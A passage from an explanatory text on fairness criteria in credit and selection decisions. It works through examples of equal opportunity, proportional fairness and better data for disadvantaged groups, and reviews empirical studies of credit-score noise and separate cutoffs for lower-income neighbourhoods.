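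Suppose each group has 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are qualified, and there are 2,000 places. In A, 2,000 people score 0.5, meaning each has a 50 per cent chance of being qualified, and everyone else scores zero. In B the score is uninformative, so everyone scores 0.01. Choosing by score gives all the places to A and accepts 1,000 qualified people. Equal opportunity gives 39 places to A and 1,961 to B. This equalises the TPRs at about 2 per cent but accepts only 39 qualified people, 96 per cent fewer than choosing by score.

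In both examples, everyone whom the rule accepts from a group has the same score. If those scores are s_A and s_B, and the groups have equal sizes and base rates, equal opportunity keeps this share of the best total:

2s_B ÷ (s_A + s_B)

The share approaches zero as s_B does, because B then needs nearly all the places to match even a few successes in A. But an uninformative calibrated score equals the base rate, so s_B can be very small only if very few people are qualified. With a base rate of 50 per cent, equal opportunity would still keep two-thirds of the best total even if A's score were perfect. The loss is therefore greatest when searching for something rare, such as an uncommon disease or an exceptional talent.

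Bachmat and Livni Navon also simulated a less extreme case. About 0.2 per cent of people in each group were qualified, there were places for 1 per cent of everyone, and one group's scores had ten times the variance of the other's. Choosing by score gave every place to the group with the higher variance. Equal opportunity gave that group just over a quarter of the places and accepted about 30 per cent fewer qualified people than choosing by score did.

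### Proportional fairness

Bachmat and Livni Navon offer two rules that limit such losses. They adapt the first, proportional fairness, from research on dividing resources between people. For two groups of equal size, the rule picks the split of places that maximises the number of qualified people accepted from A multiplied by the number accepted from B. The product is zero if no qualified people are accepted from one group, so the rule never shuts a group out. For groups of unequal size, larger groups get more weight, so that splitting a group at random into two does not change the result.

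Under this rule, a place moves from A to B if the move raises B's total by a larger percentage than it lowers A's. In the loan example, the product is 0.8a × 0.5b, which is largest when a and b are equal. Each group therefore gets 250 places, which yields 200 qualified people from A and 125 from B, 325 in total. Moving one place in either direction would raise one group's total by 0.4 per cent and lower the other's by 0.4 per cent, so neither move improves the product.

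The rule amounts to maximising the total number of qualified people accepted, with a penalty for unequal results. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that its objective equals the logarithm of this total minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the groups' shares of the population differ from their shares of the qualified people accepted. In the loan example, the penalty makes accepting 325 qualified people equivalent to accepting 316 with equal results. That is still more than the 308 accepted under equal opportunity, which has no penalty.

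For two groups of equal size, proportional fairness achieves at least half of the maximum total. Let t_A and t_B be the groups' cutoffs under the proportionally fair allocation, and suppose that the allocation with the maximum total gives more places to A and fewer to B.

1. Everyone accepted from B scores at least t_B, so B's total is at least t_B × B's places.
2. At the balance, A's total ÷ t_A equals B's total ÷ t_B. A's total is therefore at least t_A × B's places.
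3. The people in A who are still waiting score at most t_A. Giving them all of B's places would add at most t_A × B's places, which is no more than A's existing total.

The best allocation therefore accepts at most twice as many qualified people as the rule does. In the example with 100,000 people per group, the rule gives each group 1,000 places and accepts 510 qualified people in total, just over half of the 1,000 that the best allocation accepts.

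The guarantee is weaker if the groups differ in size. The rule then guarantees a fraction of the best total equal to the population share of the group that the best allocation would favour, rather than half. If the score works well only for a tenth of the population, that fraction is a tenth.

Proportional fairness gives up equal treatment of qualified people. In the loan example, a qualified member of A has a 40 per cent chance of a loan and a qualified member of B has a 25 per cent chance. In the example with rare qualified people, the chances are 50 per cent and 1 per cent.

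### Achievable equal opportunity

The other rule, "achievable equal opportunity", divides the number of qualified people accepted from a group by the number of qualified people the decision-maker could have accepted by giving that group every place. The TPR instead divides by all the group's qualified members. Bachmat and Livni Navon reason that the decision-maker could not have accepted the remaining qualified people in any case, so they should not affect the comparison.

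If all 500 loans went to group A, 400 would go to qualified people, compared with 250 if they all went to group B. If each group gets 250 loans, 200 go to qualified people in A and 125 to qualified people in B, which is half of what each group would have with all 500. Proportional fairness gives the same result.

With m groups, the rule keeps at least 1/m of the best total. The decision-maker could give each group 1/m of the places and, by accepting the highest scorers first, reach at least 1/m of that group's achievable total. The best total is at most the sum of the groups' achievable totals, so 1/m of that sum is at least 1/m of the best total. Bachmat and Livni Navon construct cases that come arbitrarily close to this limit, so with ten groups the rule may lose almost nine-tenths of the best total.

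The two alternatives do not always agree. With 1,000 loans instead of 500, the lender could accept everyone in either group, and so could reach all 500 qualified people in either one. Achievable equal opportunity would then be the same as ordinary equal opportunity. It would give about 385 loans to A and 615 to B, and a total of 615 loans across both groups would go to qualified people. Proportional fairness would give each group 500 loans, and the total going to qualified people would be 650, the highest possible.

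A qualified member of B could object that achievable equal opportunity excuses the lender's ignorance. The less the lender knows about B, the fewer of B's qualified members are achievable, and the lower the TPR that counts as fair. In the example where qualified people are rare, a 50 per cent chance in A and a 1 per cent chance in B count as equal opportunity. Hardt and colleagues wanted their requirement to place the burden of poor prediction on the decision-maker, but this version shifts much of it back to the applicants.

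### How large the loss is in practice

Real programmes have sometimes equalised TPRs at almost no cost. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, examined four settings in which a positive prediction means that help is needed:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas;
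- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California;
- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador;
- a hypothetical scheme to help 1,000 school projects that might miss their target on a crowdfunding site.

A common cutoff left large gaps in TPR. In the Kansas programme, among people who needed help, white people were about 50 per cent more likely to make the list than non-white people. Rodolfa and colleagues chose separate cutoffs that equalised the TPRs on past data while keeping the list the same length, then tested them on later data. The gaps shrank substantially, and the PPV changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting. For the Kansas programme, they also varied the length of the list and again found almost no loss.

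These results are compatible with the theory. Moving a place from a person in one group to a person in another reduces the expected number of qualified people selected by the first person's chance of being qualified minus the second's. In the loan example, the difference is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so moving 308 places reduces that number by 92. The reduction is small if the people on either side of the cutoffs have similar chances. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that this was so in their settings, because short lists left many people in need just below the cutoff. They did not test that explanation, and they warn that the reduction could be larger where the data predict much less well for one group.

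Goethals and colleagues found evidence for that warning. Across six datasets, equal opportunity lowered the PPV by between 0 and 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 0.1 to 6.9 points for equal acceptance rates. But the scores were almost equally informative for the groups in each dataset, with AUCs that differed by less than 0.04, whereas the AUCs in the loan example are 0.8 and 0.5. When the researchers added noise to the disadvantaged group's data in a census dataset on income, both rules lowered the PPV by more, and the drop grew faster under equal opportunity.

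### Adding places

The cost of equal opportunity also depends on how many places there are. Goethals and colleagues found that the loss in PPV was greatest when few people could be selected in four of their datasets, at middling numbers in another, and at high numbers in the last. The loan example has its own pattern:

| Places | Qualified people accepted, highest scores | Qualified people accepted, equal opportunity | Difference |
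|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 308 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 650 | 615 | 35 |
| 1,300 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 900 | 857 | 43 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The loss disappears at 1,300 places because choosing by score accepts all of A's high scorers and 800 members of B, which happens to give both groups a TPR of 80 per cent. With 1,500 places, choosing by score accepts everyone in B, and matching the TPRs means replacing some members of B with A's low scorers.

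An institution that can expand may therefore be able to avoid part of the conflict. Goethals and colleagues observe that creating new places for a disadvantaged group is often politically easier than taking places from others. To satisfy equal opportunity and still reach 400 qualified people, the lender would need to make 650 loans instead of 500, with 250 going to A and 400 to B. The TPR would then be 40 per cent in both groups. Even then, 200 qualified members of A would lose the loans they would have had under the original rule. Protecting all of them would take 1,300 loans, 800 more than the lender started with, and half of the extra loans would end in default.

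## How making the weaker score more informative narrows the gap

Half of the extra loans in the last example would end in default, because the lender cannot tell which members of B would repay. Suppose it learns enough about B to give the group the same scores as A, with 500 people at 0.8 and 500 at 0.2. If it can still make only 500 loans, it now has 1,000 applicants at 0.8. A lottery among them gives each group about 250 loans, of which 200 go to good borrowers, so the TPR is 40 per cent in both groups. In total 400 good borrowers get loans, the same number as when every loan went to A, compared with 308 under separate cutoffs with the old scores.

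Good borrowers in A still lose from the change, because they now compete with equally promising people in B. Their chance of a loan falls from 80 to 40 per cent. If the score improved less, so that B's better half scored only 0.7, every loan would still go to A.

### What it takes to match the true positive rates

Reich calls collecting more data about a disadvantaged group "affirmative information", and contrasts it with affirmative action, which here means giving the group a lower cutoff. Her case for it rests on the theorem that the TPR of group L, which has the lower base rate, can match that of group H only if at least one of two conditions holds: L is over-represented among the people accepted, or the decisions about L are more accurate, with a PPV at least as high as H's and a higher negative predictive value (NPV).

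We saw earlier that L has the lower TPR if it is not over-represented and its PPV is lower. It remains to prove the same for the case in which L is not over-represented and its NPV is no higher than H's. Write a for a group's acceptance rate and μ for its base rate. The qualified people whom the lender refuses, as a share of all the qualified, are

false negative rate = (1 − NPV) × (1 − a) ÷ μ

Because prediction is uncertain, the factor 1 − NPV is above zero, and it is at least as large in L as in H. L's base rate is lower, so 1 ÷ μ is larger in L. L is not over-represented, so its acceptance rate is lower than H's by at least the same proportion as its base rate, which makes 1 − a larger in L too. L therefore has a higher false negative rate, and so a lower TPR.

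A lower cutoff makes L over-represented by raising its acceptance rate, while better data can make decisions about L more accurate. But the conditions describe results rather than policies, and L can be over-represented without any special treatment. In Reich's example, two groups of equal size have base rates of 10 and 90 per cent, and a lender accepts nearly everyone. About half of the people accepted come from L, although L contains only a tenth of the qualified.

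### Raising the share of ability that the score captures

In Reich's model, group H has a mean ability of 0 and group L a mean of −1, and the scores and the errors each have a variance of 1. Suppose the lender collects more data on L, which raises the variance of L's scores to 1.6 and cuts the variance of the errors to 0.4. The variance of L's ability is still 2, because the new data do not change anyone's ability. The share of this variance that the score captures, γ, rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

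The score now depends less on L's low average and more on the person's ability. For a member of L with an ability of 1, the expected score rises from 0 to 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6, slightly above the 0.5 that an equally able member of H can expect.

| Cutoff | TPR of H | TPR of L, before | TPR of L, after | FPR of L, before | FPR of L, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2% | 8.6% | 23.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
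| −1 | 97.5% | 88.0% | 98.0% | 38.0% | 34.9% |

The TPR rises and the FPR falls at both cutoffs, whereas a lower cutoff would raise both rates.

At a cutoff of −1, the lender accepts exactly half of L both before and after the score improves, because the cutoff is the group's average score. With the better score, the lender chooses more accurately among L's applicants, so L's PPV rises from 42 to 47 per cent. That is still below H's PPV of 58 per cent, so L fails the theorem's condition on accuracy. L's TPR has nonetheless overtaken H's, because the lenient cutoff had already made L over-represented and the better data then raised its TPR further.

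At a cutoff of 1, the gap shrinks from about 21 points to 6. Closing it completely at this cutoff would require the score to capture about 92 per cent of the variance in L's ability, compared with 50 per cent in H's. So when the base rates differ, equally informative scores are not enough to give the groups equal TPRs, and L's score has to be much more informative than H's.

When the base rates are equal, making the two scores equally informative closes the gap in TPR. The weak-score group from earlier sections has the same distribution of ability as the strong-score group, but its score captures only one-eighth of the variance in ability. At a cutoff of 1, its TPR is 4 per cent. Doubling the share to a quarter raises the TPR to 13 per cent, and doubling it again to one half, the strong-score group's share, raises it to 29 per cent. The two groups then have the same distribution of scores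 and abilities, so the gaps in FPR, PPV and acceptance rate close too.

### How the lender responds to better data

So far the cutoff has stayed at the same predicted ability, but a lender who cares about profit would move it. With the original data, a score of 1 meant an 84 per cent chance of being qualified. Suppose the lender breaks even at that chance, which implies that a default costs 5.3 times what a good loan earns. Better data makes the errors smaller, so members of L reach an 84 per cent chance at a score of 0.63.

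The table compares the lender's options for L at the selective end. The lender earns one unit on a good loan, and H's TPR is 29.2 per cent throughout.

| Option | Accepted | TPR of L | FPR of L | PPV of L | Gain per 1,000 members of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, cutoff 1 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% | 90.4% | 9 |
| Original data, separate cutoff of 0.33 | 9.1% | 29.2% | 2.8% | 77.0% | −41 |
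| Better data, same number of loans | 2.3% | 9.5% | 0.01% | 99.8% | 22 |
| Better data, cutoff 1 | 5.7% | 23.3% | 0.1% | 98.2% | 50 |
| Better data, cutoff 0.63 | 9.8% | 38.8% | 0.7% | 94.5% | 64 |

If the lender uses the better data only to choose more carefully and makes no extra loans, L's TPR hardly changes. The lender accepts 2.3 per cent of a group in which 24 per cent are qualified, so even perfect choices could not raise the TPR above 9.5 per cent. Nearly all the improvement in access comes from lending to more people, which the lender does because it can now find good borrowers it used to miss.

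Once the lender moves to its new break-even point, it accepts about as many members of L as under the separate cutoff, but the loans earn 64 units instead of losing 41. L's TPR is now about ten points higher than H's. Better data need not make the TPRs equal, so a lender that had to equalise them exactly would still need separate cutoffs, this time with the stricter requirement for L.

These figures leave out the cost of collecting the data. Better data raise the lender's gain by 55 units per 1,000 applicants, so a lender has a commercial reason to collect them only if they cost less per applicant than about 5.5 per cent of the profit on a good loan.

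The benefit is less certain when the lender is lenient. Suppose the lender breaks even at a 16 per cent chance of repayment, which corresponded to a score of −1 under the original data. With better data, that chance corresponds to a score of −0.63, so the lender raises its cutoff and its acceptance rate in L falls from 50 to 39 per cent. L's TPR still rises, from 88 to 93 per cent, but by half as much as it would if the cutoff stayed at −1.

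Better data can even lower a group's TPR when the decision-maker would otherwise accept people it knows little about. At a cutoff of −1 on predicted ability, the weak-score group has a TPR of 99 per cent, which falls to 97 per cent if its score becomes as good as the strong-score group's. The effect is larger in the loan example with groups A and B. At a common cutoff of 0.4, the lender accepts everyone in B when it knows nothing about them. If it learns enough to score half of B at 0.8 and half at 0.2, it refuses the lower half, including 100 people who would have repaid, and B's TPR falls from 100 to 80 per cent.

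### An experiment with household survey data

Reich used the US Census Bureau's Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) to compare lowering cutoffs with improving the data. The survey does not track loans, so Reich treated paying the rent, mortgage and utility bills in every month of a year as a substitute for repayment. Among people with more than a high-school education (group H), 93 per cent met their payments, compared with 89 per cent of those with at most a high-school education (group L).

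The starting score was a probability of payment predicted from total assets, total debt and monthly income. With this score, L had a lower FPR than H at every cutoff, as well as the lower TPR mentioned earlier. The simulated lender could remedy the TPR gap either by keeping the three-variable score and lowering L's cutoff, or by obtaining richer data about L while H's score stayed the same.

The richer data reduced the mean squared error of L's score from 0.098 to 0.092. This error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for someone who pays and 0 for someone who does not. Giving every member of L the base rate of 0.89 would produce an error of 0.89 × 0.11, or 0.098. As far as the rounded figures can show, then, the original three-variable score was barely more accurate than no score at all, and the richer data removed only about 6 per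 cent of the error. When nearly everybody pays, however, a score can do badly on this measure and still put people in a useful order.

Even this small improvement mattered when the lender was selective. Reich found that richer data then raised the chance of approval for creditworthy members of L more than lower cutoffs did. Richer data also gave the lender its own reason to approve more people, and this response produced most of the gain in the table above. The lender's return could rise too, depending on what the data cost, whereas lower cutoffs reduced it.

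The experiment supports the direction of the model's results more strongly than their size. Members of L gained reliably only under selective cutoffs, and the comparison of returns does not show whether the data would be worth their price. The added variables were also sensitive. A real lender might be unwilling to ask for them, applicants might refuse to supply them, and the law might forbid collecting them from only one group.

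### Richer data about everyone

If a lender collects more data about both groups, the gap in TPR need not shrink. In an earlier study, *A Resolution in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Lazar and Vijaykumar used the same survey and similar education groups. (Claire Lazar later published as Claire Lazar Reich.) They trained models on about 18,000 adults and tested them on about 8,000 others, predicting bill payments in 2016 from answers given two years earlier. One model used more than 800 variables on assets, debts, income and employment, chosen by hand as non-sensitive. The other used more than 1,800 variables, including demographic ones.

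Their lender regarded a default as ten times as costly as refusing a good borrower, so it required about a 91 per cent chance of repayment. The loss in the table counts one unit for each good borrower refused and ten for each default.

| Data and rule | TPR, H and L | FPR, H and L | Loss per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited data, common cutoff | 60.3% and 51.8% | 20.2% and 23.0% | 0.591 |
| Full data, common cutoff | 79.5% and 66.1% | 34.1% and 25.5% | 0.517 |
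| Full data, equal TPRs | 72.7% and 72.7% | 29.9% and 33.9% | 0.532 |

With a common cutoff, the full data raised the TPR of both groups, but it raised H's more, widening the gap from 8.5 to 13.4 points. Reich proposes enriching the data about the disadvantaged group in particular. Collecting more data about both groups is a different policy with a different effect on the gap, so this result is not evidence against Reich's proposal.

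The last row combines full data with equal opportunity. Good borrowers in both groups then had a better chance of a loan than those in either group had with the limited data, and the lender's loss was 10 per cent lower. So better data can reduce a lender's loss by more than a fairness rule adds to it. However, good borrowers in H had a chance of a loan almost seven points lower than under the unadjusted full model.

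### When a calibrated score can give equal error rates

Lazar and Vijaykumar equalised the TPRs in the last row by adjusting the scores, so the lender could use one cutoff for everybody. The adjusted scores were still calibrated, and the mean squared error rose only from 0.072 to 0.073.

Such an adjustment can sometimes equalise the FPRs as well. This is consistent with the proofs that calibration and equalised odds conflict, because in those proofs both requirements apply to the same thing, either the score or the decision. Lazar and Vijaykumar instead require the score to be calibrated and the resulting decision to have equal error rates. They ask when both are possible, given that the lender will accept exactly those people whose score reaches its break-even point.

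Their answer starts from a test of whether any calibrated score could produce a given set of decisions. The decisions pass if, in each group, the share of accepted people who are qualified is at least the cutoff and the share of refused people who are qualified is below it. Decisions made with a calibrated score always pass, because everyone accepted scores at least the cutoff, everyone refused scores below it, and calibration makes the average score of the people accepted or refused equal the share of them who are qualified. Conversely, if the decisions pass, we can give all the accepted people in a group one score, their PPV, and all the refused people another, the share of them who are qualified. That two-valued score is calibrated and produces the decisions.

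Suppose that 60 per cent of H and 40 per cent of L are qualified, and that the cutoff is 50 per cent. Equalised odds puts both groups at the same TPR and FPR. The test is harder for L to pass on the accepted side, since fewer of its members are qualified, and there it requires

0.4 × TPR ≥ 0.6 × FPR

The test is harder for H on the refused side, where it requires

0.6 × (1 − TPR) < 0.4 × (1 − FPR)

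On the ROC plot, each requirement is met above a straight line, and the two lines cross at an FPR of 40 per cent and a TPR of 60 per cent. A solution exists only if both groups' ROC curves pass above that point. If L's score is uninformative, its curve is the diagonal, where an FPR of 40 per cent gives a TPR of only 40 per cent, so no solution exists. A calibrated score would then lead the lender to refuse everyone in L, and equal error rates would require it to refuse everyone in H too, although most of them are qualified.

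The base rates and the cutoff fix the position of the crossing point, so only the height of the curves can change. More informative data raise the curves, which can make a solution possible, and removing data can only make one harder to find. Informativeness matters only if the cutoff lies between the two base rates. If the cutoff is above both, refusing everyone trivially satisfies both requirements, and if it is below both, accepting everyone does.

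With the COMPAS scores, Lazar and Vijaykumar used a cutoff of a 54 per cent chance of not reoffending, which falls between the base rates of about 49 per cent for black defendants and 61 per cent for white defendants. The ROC curves were high enough for the adjusted scores to give both groups the same error rates while remaining calibrated.

However, the adjustment equalises the groups partly by discarding information the lender has. It moves some people's scores at random, and the resulting scores are always less spread out than the originals, which makes a calibrated score less informative.

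### Making the better score worse

A lender could also close the gap by making H's score less informative. If the score captured only about 19 per cent of the variance in ability instead of 50, predictions for H's members would cluster closer to the average, and at a cutoff of 1 H's TPR would fall from 29 to 9 per cent, the same as L's with the original data. Nobody in L would gain a loan, and more than two-thirds of the good borrowers in H who had been getting loans would lose them. At a cutoff of −1, a less informative score would not close the gap, because it would raise H's TPR.

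Reich rejects this approach because accuracy for individuals is itself a kind of fairness, which people in the higher-scoring group are owed too. In *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018) also object to the lotteries that equalised odds imposes on a well-predicted group. The lotteries waste information, and the people they affect are chosen by chance and may not be the ones the decision-maker was unsure about. Neither group would choose the lotteries, since the poorly predicted group gains nothing and the well-predicted group loses.

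That last objection is decisive when the decision-maker can accept as many people as it likes, but fails when places are limited. In the example with 500 loans, ignoring A's scores would free about 250 loans for B, and half of them would go to good borrowers. B's members would have a reason to want this, even though fewer good borrowers would get loans in total. Giving B scores as informative as A's would help B more, without reducing the total number of good borrowers who get loans.

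### Choosing whose data to collect

Noriega-Campero and colleagues propose that, when information costs money, a decision-maker should give each group its own information budget and ask more questions about the group that is harder to predict. In one test, they used a survey of 70,305 Mexican households to predict poverty from up to 183 facts about each household. Poverty was easier to predict for urban households than for rural ones. Asking different numbers of questions in the two groups could equalise both the TPR and the FPR without a lottery. With the same total budget, this also produced fewer errors of both kinds than the lottery method over most of the range.

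Their budgets still involve some levelling down, because under a fixed total, each extra question for one group means fewer for the other. The questions can also run out before the gap is closed. In a census dataset on income, the researchers found no useful pair of error rates achievable for both white and non-white people, so they could not equalise both rates.

A finer method sets a separate budget for each person. The decision-maker keeps asking until the predicted probability is clearly high or clearly low, or until further answers stop helping. This usually worked better than setting budgets by group. Newer methods are better at choosing which fact to collect next. In *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*, Meng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate a ranking that requires already knowing the missing facts and the outcome. The model achieved 90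 per cent of the possible gain in accuracy for less than a quarter of the cost of acquiring everything. Their goal was to improve overall accuracy, not to narrow the gap between groups.

In *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2019), the lender pays for screening and loans from the same budget. In the paper's example, the lender has $2,000 and 13 applicants. A loan costs $400 and screening an applicant costs $50. Five applicants have good credit histories, and a loan to any of them is worth $750. The other eight have no history. Loans to half of them are worth $1,000 and loans to the rest are worth nothing, for an average of $500. Without screening, the lender makes five loans to the people with histories, for a total value of $3,750. If it spends $400 on screening the other eight, it can expect to find four people whose loans are worth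 $1,000 each. It can then afford exactly those four loans, for a total value of $4,000, and refuses everyone with a credit history.

Screening someone is worth paying for only if the result could change the lender's decision, so the best candidates are people near the cutoff about whom the lender is unsure. When a score is uninformative for a group, everyone in the group looks equally promising. The lender then has no basis for choosing whom to screen and may have to screen many of them.

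Cai and colleagues tested this case on data about 1,000 German borrowers. The group to be helped was people who did not own their home. Of these, 60 per cent were creditworthy, compared with 74 per cent of homeowners. The lender had a full prediction for each homeowner, but knew only the base rate for non-owners unless it paid $100 each to screen them. Each loan cost $1,000 from a budget of $150,000. Society gained $1,000 from each repaid loan and lost $200 from each default.

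The researchers then required loans to non-owners to produce $50,000 of value. Without screening, a loan to an average non-owner is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 200 = $520, so about 96 of the 150 loans must go to non-owners chosen at random. The total value is $102,000 without screening and $119,000 with it, a gain of 17 per cent after paying for the screening. This gain is probably overstated, because the researchers fitted the prediction model to the same 1,000 people it then scored, and treated its predictions as correct. They also set a minimum value for the group instead of equalising TPRs, because they worry that matching error rates can hurt the people it is meant to help.

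All these methods gather more facts about the applicants. A score can also be weak because the model learned from too few people like them, and then the remedy is more past cases. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) works out how to divide a fixed number of cases between two groups when a single linear model is used for both. If the lender already knows how applicants' characteristics are distributed, it should collect more repayment records from the group that has more weight in its objective, less predictable outcomes or more varied characteristics. If it does not know this, and the signs of a good borrower differ greatly between the groups, it should collect similar numbers from each. The paper also shows that working from limited data can raise one group's prediction error while lowering the other's, so a lender trying to balance the groups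 may miss its target without noticing.

The choice of cases can matter a great deal when sources differ in price and in the people they cover. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026) compares an optimised buying plan with one that samples every source equally. In one test with a $500 budget, the optimised plan produced a classifier with an error rate about 2 percentage points above that of the best possible linear rule. With equal sampling, the classifier's error rate was more than 20 points above it.

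More information does not always make selection fairer when the decision-maker always picks the best candidates. *Majorized Bayesian Persuasion and Fair Selection* (2024) shows that revealing every candidate's exact quality can produce a far from fair result, even if quality takes only three values. If candidates reveal only part of the truth, several may look about equally good, and the decision-maker can then share out the places among them with little loss of quality. In the loan example, full information about B equalised the groups because they had the same share of good borrowers. If B had fewer of the very best borrowers, a lender with perfect knowledge and few loans to make would give most of them to A without misjudging anyone.

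## What consumer credit records show

In the worked examples, we chose how informative each group's score was. Credit bureaus hold files on most American adults, and economists have used these files to measure how much real scores differ between groups and to simulate lending under separate cutoffs.

Real credit scores differ between groups in their average level as well as in how well they predict. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit bureau and census records for the whole population and found large differences in credit scores by race, class and home town. These differences appear by age 25 and last throughout life, and most of the difference comes from missed payments in early adulthood. Even a perfect score would therefore be lower on average for some groups, whatever the reasons for those missed payments. These differences in average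 score don't measure how well the score separates good borrowers from bad ones within each group.

### A noisier score for minority and low-income applicants

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured that separation among people who applied for mortgages. They linked the files of 50 million consumers from the credit bureau TransUnion, covering 2009 to 2017, to property deeds, information on lenders and a marketing database. They used names and addresses in the marketing data to estimate who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and counted the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income. They tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score.

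It is usually hard to tell whether refused applicants would have defaulted, because they have no mortgage to default on. Blattner and Nelson treated people as refused if a mortgage lender had checked their file and no new mortgage followed within three quarters, although some of these people may have changed their minds. They counted any applicant who fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying as a defaulter. More than 90 per cent of applicants had some loan on file, and among those who did get mortgages, default on other debts was closely correlated with default on the mortgage.

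| Mortgage applicants | AUC of the credit score |
|---|---|
| Non-minority | 0.863 |
| Minority | 0.805 |
| Higher-income | 0.868 |
| Low-income | 0.787 |

The AUC is about 7 per cent lower for minority applicants and 9 per cent lower for low-income applicants. The gap between the strong-score and weak-score groups in the earlier examples (0.83 and 0.66) was two to three times as large. Blattner and Nelson found that the gaps tended to be smaller among approved applicants, so a lender that checks its score only on its own borrowers will probably underestimate the gaps among all applicants.

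Minority and low-income applicants are harder to rank partly because their true default risks are more alike, according to a model that Blattner and Nelson fitted to the data. In the same model, the noise in the score also has a standard deviation 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others.

### Why the score is noisier

A formula fitted to everybody might fit the majority well and other people badly. To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models of default on about 365,000 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit file. They tried a separate model for each group and a joint model that gave the groups equal weight. Neither approach narrowed the gap in accuracy between groups much.

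Differences in what the credit files contained mattered more, accounting for about half of the gap in AUC for both minority and low-income applicants. The commercial score had an AUC of 0.72 among applicants with only one or two accounts on file, compared with 0.85 among those with 10 to 14. It also had a lower AUC for people with a serious default in their past (0.72) than for people with clean files (0.82). Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious default in their past.

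The rest of the gap was mostly among people with clean files, for whom the score has to predict a first default. Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files omit, but the gap did not shrink. They suspect that minority and low-income applicants have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict from any file, but they did not observe income shocks directly. If they are right, a longer credit history would remove only part of the noise.

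### What equal precision would do to approvals

Blattner and Nelson estimated how much the noise harms applicants by modelling a mortgage lender that has two imperfect signals of each applicant's risk. One is the credit score, and the other combines everything else the lender knows, such as debts relative to income.

The model needs the default rate of people who only just get a loan. Blattner and Nelson found it using the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law under which regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in lower-income areas. Banks lend more in those areas shortly before an examination. The extra borrowers are people the bank would otherwise have refused, so their default rate is approximately the rate at the cutoff.

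Comparing the default rate of borrowers the lender only just accepted with the average among all borrowers shows how much the lender knows. If its information were useless, these borrowers would default no more often than the rest. In the data, they defaulted one to six percentage points more often than the average borrower in their own group.

Blattner and Nelson then reduced the noise in the minority score to the level for other applicants, left everyone's true risk unchanged, and let the lender choose a new break-even cutoff. Before this change, the lender approved about 35 per cent of minority applicants and more than half of the others. Afterwards, minority approvals rose by eight percentage points, which closed about half of the gap. Nearly half of that increase came from fewer refusals of people whom a lender who knew their true risk would have approved.

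Low-income applicants gained much less, with equal precision raising their approval rate by only 0.8 points. This was partly because the lender also stopped approving people whose risk was too high, as in the earlier example of group B under a lenient cutoff. Blattner and Nelson's claim that equal precision could roughly halve the disparities therefore holds for the approval rates of minority applicants but not low-income ones. The claimed reduction is also best read as an upper limit, since equal precision may be impossible if some defaults are inherently harder to predict.

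### Separate cutoffs for lower-income neighbourhoods

In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, the study behind the Philadelphia Fed's online guide, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) kept the noisy score and changed the cutoff. They used credit files from 2000 to 2021, drawn at random from a panel that covers 5 per cent of Americans with a file at the credit bureau Equifax. The files do not record race or income, so they compared neighbourhoods. A neighbourhood counted as lower-income if its median income was below 80 per cent of the median for the surrounding metropolitan area, or for the state if it was outside one.

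The sample excludes people who were already in default, whom lenders usually leave out when they build a score. About 18 per cent of the people who were up to date with their payments lived in lower-income neighbourhoods. Over the next two years, 14.0 per cent of this group fell at least 90 days behind on some account, compared with 7.8 per cent of those living elsewhere.

Two models predicted who would default. One was a logistic regression, the traditional method in credit scoring. The other was XGBoost, a machine-learning method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each focused on the cases that the previous trees predicted badly. Neither model used the person's neighbourhood. In each of eight rounds covering 2004 to 2019, both models were trained on two years of records and tested on people's repayments several years later.

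The simulated lender earned one unit on a good loan and lost four on a default, so it broke even on an applicant with an 80 per cent chance of repaying. In the training data for the last round, the most profitable single cutoff on the XGBoost score approved 85 per cent of good borrowers in lower-income neighbourhoods and 91 per cent elsewhere. At a given cutoff, defaulters in lower-income neighbourhoods were also slightly more likely to be approved than defaulters elsewhere. If scores in lower-income neighbourhoods had only been shifted down, both good borrowers and defaulters there would have been approved less often than those elsewhere. The score was therefore less informative about these neighbourhoods.

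Meursault and colleagues lowered the cutoff for lower-income neighbourhoods until the TPR there also reached about 91 per cent, and left the other cutoff unchanged. The method of Hardt and colleagues would instead have used the shared TPR that costs the lender least, which usually means raising the better-predicted group's cutoff a little. Meursault and colleagues gave up that saving so that nobody would lose a loan.

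They then applied cutoffs chosen this way to the later records in all eight rounds. The table gives the results for lower-income neighbourhoods as shares of everyone in the group, so its figures are not comparable with the TPRs of 85 and 91 per cent.

| | Common cutoff | Separate cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 58.6% | 68.2% |
| Approved and defaulted | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| All approved | 60.9% | 72.3% |
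| PPV | 96% | 94% |

Assuming that 14 per cent of people in lower-income neighbourhoods default, as in the records as a whole, the lower cutoff raised their false positive rate (the share of defaulters who get loans) from about 16 to 29 per cent. This rate was already higher in lower-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere, so the lower cutoff widened the gap. It also reduced the lender's simulated profit by about 0.6 per cent.

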